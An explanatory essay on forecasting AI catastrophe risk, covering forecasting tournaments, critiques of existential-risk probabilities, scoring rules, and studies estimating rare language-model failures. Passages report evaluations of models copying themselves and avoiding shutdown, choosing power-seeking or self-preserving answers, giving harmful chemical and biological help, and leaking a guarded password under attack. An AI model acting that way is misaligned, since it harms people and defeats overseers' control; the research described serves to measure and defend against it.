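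The adversarial collaboration did little better at narrowing the disagreement, although the median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned expert for 31. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned experts lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received after GPT-4's release, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

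Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two camps. According to Karger, the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the other camp's 20%.

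This stems from a disagreement about which past cases matter. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. This is the reference class problem again, and it remained unresolved after 80 hours of work.

The numbers also depend on who takes part. According to comments under the XPT announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he hadn't noticed anyone in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Astral Codex Ten. The XPT's experts gave 12% by 2100 and LEAP's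 gave 5%, but LEAP draws on a different pool, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

### How the forecasts had turned out by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given in 2022 to what actually happened:

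| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters also underestimated training costs. Their median forecast for the cost of training the most expensive AI model by 2024 was $35 million, but a 2023 leak cited by Astral Codex Ten put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

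The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but their lead is easy to overstate. They had given each outcome in the table two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four reflect the same surprise about how quickly language models would improve, so the fair figure is probably much closer to the odds from a single outcome.

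The experts also did worse on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups expected far more carbon capture than there was, and the experts overestimated it by more. One explanation for both results is that specialists tend to expect quick progress in their own field, and AI happened to be the field where it occurred.

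Across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the educated public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

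### What fast progress says about the risk

These misses don't by themselves show that forecasters have underestimated the risk of catastrophe, because the speed of AI progress is only one input to that estimate. Forecasters have said roughly how much weight they give it. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and at 5% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Somebody who is sure of rapid progress should therefore start from the experts' 5% rather than their overall 2%, but that certainty alone does not justify an estimate of 20%.

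In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which rose to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Under the same assumption, the AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%, so the gap between the groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold. In the adversarial collaboration, both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than 150.

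Most of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI exists: whether it will develop goals that endanger people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The resolved AI questions were about benchmarks and other signs of progress, so a forecaster could have answered them all correctly and still be wrong about these later outcomes. LEAP's forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt safeguards before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

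The record doesn't help identify whom to believe, either. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. However, people who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the AI experts, the best fifth at this, only five people, gave a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for the whole group. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did well at this mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have talked to each other a lot.

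### AI models as forecasters

Researchers now ask AI models these questions because the models have become good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test. The institute takes this as some evidence that AI forecasting may now be as good as any available.

Models also have practical advantages. Fatigue doesn't limit how many questions they can answer, so the institute can ask about many dates and levels of harm, and ask again whenever the news changes. It can also ask how the risk depends on AI progress. A model's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of about 1.4 on the assumption that AI capabilities would be near the top of the model's forecast range six months later.

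This is a good reason to trust the models as much as human forecasters, though human forecasts of catastrophes may not deserve much trust. The models' record comes from questions that could be scored, and matching superforecasters is not much reassurance about AI itself, because superforecasters did poorly on that subject. The models' forecasts also varied. The probability of a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since the median of the four was 6%, the other two forecasts must each have been at least 4.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier. With only four models, replacing one could noticeably change the median even if nothing in the world had changed.

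The models are also not an independent check on the human panels. They learned from human writing, including years of argument about AI risk and very likely the XPT's published results. If a model gives 12.3% by 2100 and the XPT's experts gave 12%, the model may have reached its figure by reasoning, or it may have drawn on the XPT's figure in its training data.

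## Checking a forecast that experience cannot test

Nobody can score a forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 until 2050, and even then the outcome may be weak evidence of who forecast well. If no catastrophe has happened by then, a forecaster who gave a 2% chance of one will have given the actual outcome a 98% chance, and a forecaster who gave one in a million will have given it almost 100%, so the evidence would barely favour the second. But someone who has to act on the forecast now can still check four things: what the number is based on, whether the forecaster's record could have exposed a lack of skill, how likely the reasoning is to contain a mistake, and how much the absence of past catastrophes should reassure them.

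### What the number rests on

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The estimate can be inductive, based on past cases; deductive, based on a model the sceptic already accepts; or subjective, based on the forecaster's own judgement, which the sceptic has to take on trust. These resemble Knight's three kinds of probability.

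Asteroids show how good an estimate of a rare disaster can be. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites an estimate that an asteroid at least 5 kilometres across arrives about once in 6 million years, or a chance of about 1 in 60,000 per century.

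Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable reference class for AI catastrophe. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these can be used to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is no accepted theory either. Some researchers assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is irrelevant to whether people could control it. Forecasters are left with judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that an insurer's choice of data might change a driver's estimated risk of an accident by 20%, while the upper-quartile estimate of extinction risk among the XPT's AI experts and the lower-quartile estimate among its superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100.

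They also concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", and their critics build on this. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and they can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks every estimate of existential risk includes some made-up numbers. Even the asteroid estimate isn't purely physical. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a government could mistake a small impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

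The critics are right that a forecast shouldn't be discarded just because its basis is weak, but the weakness is a reason to ask how the number was calculated. Suppose a forecaster reaches 2% by multiplying a 50% chance of very powerful AI by 2050, a 20% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 20% chance that this kills a tenth of humanity. Trends in AI progress provide some evidence about the first figure, but the other two are mostly judgement. If each of those two could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 18%.

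Forecasters should also show what they assume about prevention. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that if we were sure of deflecting any asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be about zero, but this wouldn't be a reason to stop deflecting them. Similarly, if a forecaster expects safeguards to stop nine out of ten catastrophes, a forecast of 2% means a risk of 20% without them. The commenter doubts that anyone can define a "no safeguards" baseline for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

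### Whether a record could reveal skill

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks, so a good record can't make up for the lack of a good basis for such forecasts. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that F and G would each have to answer about 100 million questions for F to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, or about a trillion on the Brier score.

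To see why, let ε be G's floor of 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the questions have a true probability below the floor, so F and G use the same rule for the other 99%. On the questions below the floor, F's expected advantage is about ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it is therefore about ε² or ε³. Luck makes an average over N questions vary by roughly √(0.1/N), so F's advantage stands out only when N reaches about

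1/ε⁴ = 100 million (logarithmic score), or 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion (Brier score).

These are rough figures. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out constant factors, and including them raises the logarithmic figure to a billion or more.

The result depends heavily on F and G answering different questions, since one of them can win just by getting easier ones. If they answered the same questions, they would tie on all but the roughly 1% whose true probability is below 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, and the whole difference between F and G would come from about 1,000 of them.

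It is therefore much more efficient to ask only about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A rival forecaster who gave each event a chance of one in a million would have given this outcome a chance of nearly 100%, so the record favours the rival's forecast by about 20 to 1. This kind of exaggeration can therefore be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Earthquake forecasters already work with large numbers of rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers up to 20,000 bins, each with a chance of one in a thousand, and recommends checking before the results arrive whether there will be enough data to tell two forecasts apart.

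One way such a test can still go wrong is by mixing rare events with ordinary ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but knows nothing about the others gets a Brier score of about 0.125 (lower is better). One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others gets about 0.1.

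Another mistake is to choose the questions after seeing what happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging people only on extreme events that occurred encourages them to exaggerate the risk of such events, because someone who predicts a crash every week will have predicted every crash. Recording outcomes incorrectly is also a problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites an error rate of 1–5% when software looks up the outcomes. Even at 1%, the software would wrongly record about three of the 300 non-events as having happened, which is as many as the exaggerating forecaster predicted.

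The choice of score also matters. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true probability of 10%, for which a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than one of 25%. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the average, 0.505%. Since that is the right probability for a person with those beliefs, the score doesn't inflate the forecast.

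Even a well-designed test can't check a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to record that the forecast had been too low. There is also only one world, so a tester can't collect 300 independent chances of extinction and must use other rare events instead. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting those events would carry over to AI, just as an excellent record on elections wouldn't make a forecast of an alien landing believable. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could score the forecast, but it would still be only one question, and the wait for an answer could be very long.

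A test could at least show whether a forecaster can handle tiny probabilities. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Avital Morris notes that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked about them. The institute planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the true odds are known. Running a simulation a million times, for example, could show whether a disaster happens once in 1,000 runs or once in 100,000. A forecaster who couldn't tell those odds apart would deserve little trust on AI. Success would be weaker evidence, because nobody knows how closely the simulation resembles the real problem.

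An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus argued in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that probabilities make people accountable because others can track who is right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI milestones, but they disagree with the reply about whether forecasts of catastrophe should inform policy. The XPT's results suggest that a good record on milestones may not help much with forecasts of catastrophe.

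### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring, the method the XPT used, avoids the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested it on questions that would have answers within weeks, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcome, and another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group's prizes were random.

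On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for people predicting the outcome, −0.52 for those predicting the superforecasters' forecasts, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, covering each person's whole range of forecasts, those predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than those predicting the outcome (−0.51 against −0.61) but still beat the control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on ordinary questions.

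When forecasters are scored on how closely they agree, they can all do well by giving the same answer, even a careless one. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they would score equally well each time. The proposed solution is to include at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious. If the others expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, their best strategy is to do the work too.

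But hard work doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. In the mathematical model behind the method, each forecaster gets independent information whose errors average out to zero. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%, but everyone has read the same persuasive arguments and arrives at 3%. They all predict that the others will say 3%, and get excellent scores for a forecast that is 30 times too high. If the true risk were 3% and everyone said 0.1%, their scores would be just as good.

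Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have no good reason to expect bias from each other. That reasoning holds for elections, where the results would soon reveal a shared bias, but not for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the XPT's published medians give future participants an obvious number to agree on. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves call such scores a "silver standard" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) and recommend treating them warily.

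Forecasters may also share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that forecasters overlap with the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The two deliberately leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. That may be sensible in a political argument, but anyone who wants the best estimate has to consider errors in both directions. For example, the XPT's superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

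### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small probabilities need a separate correction. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that figure holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A),

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1 in 10,000. The second term is 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the expert's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

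A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high and the science is mature. Physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It produced 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

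Particle colliders provide a closer parallel to AI, because some people feared that one could destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put one such risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist discussing the later Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. But replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the calculation above still gives a total of 1 in 10 million, so past a certain point, a smaller number from the same argument gives no extra reassurance.

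A second, independent argument makes a forecast that experience cannot test more trustworthy. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Defenders of the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, arguing first that any tiny black hole it produced would evaporate. They also argued that a black hole that didn't evaporate would grow too slowly to matter, as shown by the long lives of certain dense stars that cosmic rays constantly bombard.

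The weak point of the correction is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest figure to estimate. If it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000, the total risk in the example would be 1 in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that any forecast which allows for such mistakes must be a guess, since a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong. That is true, but leaving out the correction amounts to guessing that this chance is zero.

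The correction matters most for very confident AI forecasts. The XPT superforecasters gave a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI by 2030. If that figure doesn't already allow for flawed reasoning, a 1% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, with a 0.1% risk in that case, raises the total to about 11 in a million. The correction lowers very high forecasts. Someone who gives 99.99%, but admits a 10% chance of a flaw that would leave the risk at 5%, should say about 90%. A forecast of 2% could move either way. With a 10% chance of a flaw, it would fall to 1.8% if the risk given the flaw were zero and rise to 3.8% if that risk were 20%.

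### What a clean record shows

People sometimes take comfort from the fact that AI hasn't caused a catastrophe yet. The rule of three shows how much comfort that should be. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence its probability per trial is below about

3/n.

This reverses the calculation for the 300 rare events, since 3/300 is 1%. The result is an upper limit, so the true probability could be far lower.

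Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, so the rule puts the natural risk of extinction below about 1 in 67,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a slightly looser standard and get a limit of 1 in 87,000. They stress that the limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, not new, human-made ones.

AI has a much shorter record. ChatGPT came out about four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above 53%. (This figure comes from solving (1 − p)⁴ = 5%, because the 3/n shortcut is too crude for so few trials.) The expert panel's forecasts imply an annual risk of 0.06% to 0.09%, and ruling that out by the same standard would take between 3,300 and 5,000 years without a catastrophe. Both calculations assume that each year is a comparable trial, but if AI systems have so far been too weak to cause a catastrophe, the record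 contains no trials.

A long record may also mislead, because people can look back only on a past that somebody survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes us systematically underestimate how often disasters that could have wiped us out occur. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a given period, and suppose life survives only one eruption in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and 50 have one and survive. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to look back, only one in 11 has had an eruption. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

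Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion. Survivors on a planet have to infer the true rate from their own history, by asking which rate makes that history most likely. Suppose they find one eruption in 11 periods. Out of a million planets with a true rate of one in two, about 540 would have that history and still have life. Out of a million with a true rate of one in 11, about 38,600 would. The survivors' history therefore favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The danger of an eruption doesn't affect this comparison, because one eruption is equally likely to be fatal at either rate. Long survival is evidence that the danger is low, and this cancels out the bias. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, makes a similar criticism.

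Thomas has the better argument, though it relies on a disputed view about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues say that the Brookhaven collider ran for five years on a safety report that was flawed because it ignored this selection effect. If Thomas is right, this example needs correcting, because the report was not wrong to ignore the effect and the supposed correction introduced an error.

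Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also found that this selection effect is probably small for human survival. If extinction were very common, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would mostly be those that developed science unusually fast, so their histories would be short, but ours is long. When they modelled the development of science as a single chance event, allowing for selection changed their limits on the extinction risk by less than a factor of two. Our survival would be weak evidence about the risk only if science almost always took a very long time to develop.

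The dispute makes little practical difference for AI. A four-year record would be too short to reassure anyone even without a selection effect, and billions of people would survive to remember a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

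## Estimating rare AI failures from tests and scenarios

Developers can't test for a global catastrophe, but they can test for smaller failures that might contribute to one, such as a model explaining how to make a chemical weapon. These tests can miss rare failures because people use a model far more often than its developer can test it. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. The developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that 10 million uses would produce no more than one failure on average.

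The count also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds cases where the model failed to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. The measured gap between models changes with the definition.

Asking each question only once can hide a lot of risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Most of the requests that the model seemed to handle safely therefore had a low but nonzero chance of failure, and these low chances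 can be used to make forecasts.

### Extending a line from tests to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not appeared in any test. For each test query, they first estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They keep the ten queries with the highest p, because the riskiest queries usually account for much of the risk, and convert each p to a score:

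score = −ln(−ln p).

They then plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line far enough into the tail, so they fit a line to the ten points and extend it to rarer queries. This amounts to assuming that the generalised Pareto parameter ξ is zero for the scores instead of estimating it.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a p of about 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

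The line can also be used to forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers n queries once each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 10,000 independent queries that each have a 0.03% chance of failure, it is about 95%.

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries, and about 20 with 1,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still less than two percentage points. The forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by a factor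 of more than a hundred on average.

They did better at forecasting how common very risky queries would be, and were typically off by a factor of six or seven. A rival method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of thousands. This is good evidence for estimating a tail from the upper part of the data. The line also underestimated the riskiest query less often than the bell curve did, 34% of the time against 72%.

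Most of these tests used a stand-in for harm that takes little compute, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step. Their forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. They also tested whether instructions from a business customer could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Where no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, their forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the 18 points for a forecast based on a bell curve.

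The deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they haven't checked this.

Estimating a rare failure rate by sampling whole answers takes many samples. Angell and colleagues found a way to use 10 to 20 times fewer. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 30% of the time, and each of those answers is 3,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original. The original's failure rate is then 0.3/3,000, or one in 10,000. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

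Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a query can greatly change its estimated risk. They had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, while a reworded version had a 19% chance. They could still predict the worst risk in a new set of queries from the distribution of risks in a test set. But the new set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and because they split the queries at random, both sets would have included rewordings of the same requests.

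### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the line on real messages to chatbots marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The line's forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all eleven models.

They show mathematically how such errors arise. Ten scores are a small sample, so chance alone tilts the line, usually making the forecast too high. The true tail may also bend away from the line in either direction. Finally, if the deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of query that is missing from the test set, the forecast can be far too low. No forecasting method can fix this problem if the model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind.

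Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger mock deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the mock deployment, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it. A filter blocks any adjustment signal that would raise an input's risk score.

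In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. Training with the new method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which means the error fell by a factor of about eight. Ordinary training to reduce leaks cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than training the agent to perform well, although the new method gained more from a further statistical correction.

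A more forecastable agent is not necessarily safer. A model that always reveals the password, for example, is perfectly predictable. Schwarzer and Niekum saw a milder version of this when they removed the filter and kept the same split throughout training. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the filter, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with ordinary safety training, so the safety gain depends on the filter.

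Forecasts also improved partly because training lowered the risks and squeezed them closer together, which shrinks the error even if the line fits no better. In a harder version of the password game, the squared error fell by a factor of 185, but after one possible correction for the squeezing, the error was five times larger than before training. A gentler method that limits both effects reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 after the correction. On the toxic messages, it reduced the error by a factor of about 3.2 with or without the correction. These smaller gains are better evidence that training can straighten a model's tail.

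Training a model against a score can teach it to improve the score without improving the behavior the score is meant to measure. The score in the password game covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies and found 388 leaks before training and none after. That is reassuring for this game, but their largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The deployments in the two main experiments were also only 20 times larger than the test sets.

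A forecastable model could still make people safer indirectly, if the developer sees an alarming forecast and decides not to release it.

### Scenarios and an insurer's arithmetic

These methods estimate how often a model misbehaves, not how much harm follows, and they cover only behaviours that somebody has thought to test for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate losses from events that haven't happened. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost. The results go into a running total, and the process repeats with a new story.

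The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material across Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind, because underwriters can't price a risk described only as "a terrorist attack".

The total comes from a compound Poisson model, which is common in insurance. Events arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss Z drawn from some distribution. Over t years, the total loss is

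X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of events. If the average loss per event is ξ (unrelated to the ξ that measures a tail), the expected total is λ · t · ξ, or frequency times severity. Carpenter and colleagues give no figures for AI, so these are invented:

| Scenario | Events per year (λ) | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI update stops many businesses | 0.2 | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
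| AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid | 0.02 | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.001 | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| All three | 0.221 | | $11.4 billion |

The pandemic accounts for 88% of the expected loss, but there is a 99% chance that none will occur in a given decade. Expected losses over a decade are $114 billion, but only $14 billion if there is no pandemic. Each scenario adds λ(σ² + ξ²) to the yearly variance, where λ is the expected number of events per year, and ξ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss per event. If every event of a given kind costs the same, σ is zero and the standard deviation of the total yearly loss is about $316 billion, or 28 times the mean. An insurer that collected the expected loss each year would go bankrupt after the first pandemic.

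The total also depends heavily on the underwriters' guess about how often the rarest scenario occurs. The expected loss would be $101 billion a year if pandemics of this kind came once a century instead of once a millennium, and $2.4 billion if they came once in 10,000 years. The model also assumes a finite average loss, which rules out the fattest tails unless the loss has an upper limit.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the expected loss. But they measure the shortfall against the speculators' own estimate rather than the true expected loss, so the proof shows only that leaving out some losses makes the total smaller. They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these errors average out to zero. As with reciprocal scoring, the process would not reveal a bias that all the underwriters shared.

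The more practical benefit comes from separating storytellers from underwriters. A frightening story can make an event seem likely, and an underwriter who didn't help write it may find it easier to assign the event a very low rate. A detailed story also shows where someone could have stepped in to prevent the disaster, which is useful even if the rate is wrong.

### When the untested part is different

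All three approaches assume that the same process produces both the unseen part of the tail and the part that has been tested or priced. Jones and colleagues assume that the line continues beyond the cases they tested, as do Schwarzer and Niekum. Underwriters make a similar assumption when they use their experience of old disasters to price a new kind. Anyone who treats the underwriters' total as complete also assumes that events nobody has imagined would add little to it.

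New capabilities can break this assumption. A model that is too weak to plan a cyberattack will pass every test of whether it helps with one, but those results provide almost no evidence about how a more capable successor will behave. A forecast for one model therefore no longer applies once the developer replaces it.

New uses can make a forecast unreliable even if the model stays the same. Angell and colleagues tested single questions, but people now give models tools and leave them to work for hours. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different extremes. When they drew the test set only from the mildest kind of attack on the password, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast more than quadrupled. Training fixed this, but only because they already had samples of the other attacks.

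In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts with a fixed random procedure instead of guessing how people will use a model. This allows a fair comparison between models, but they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often failures will happen in real use. Changing the procedure changed the probabilities substantially.

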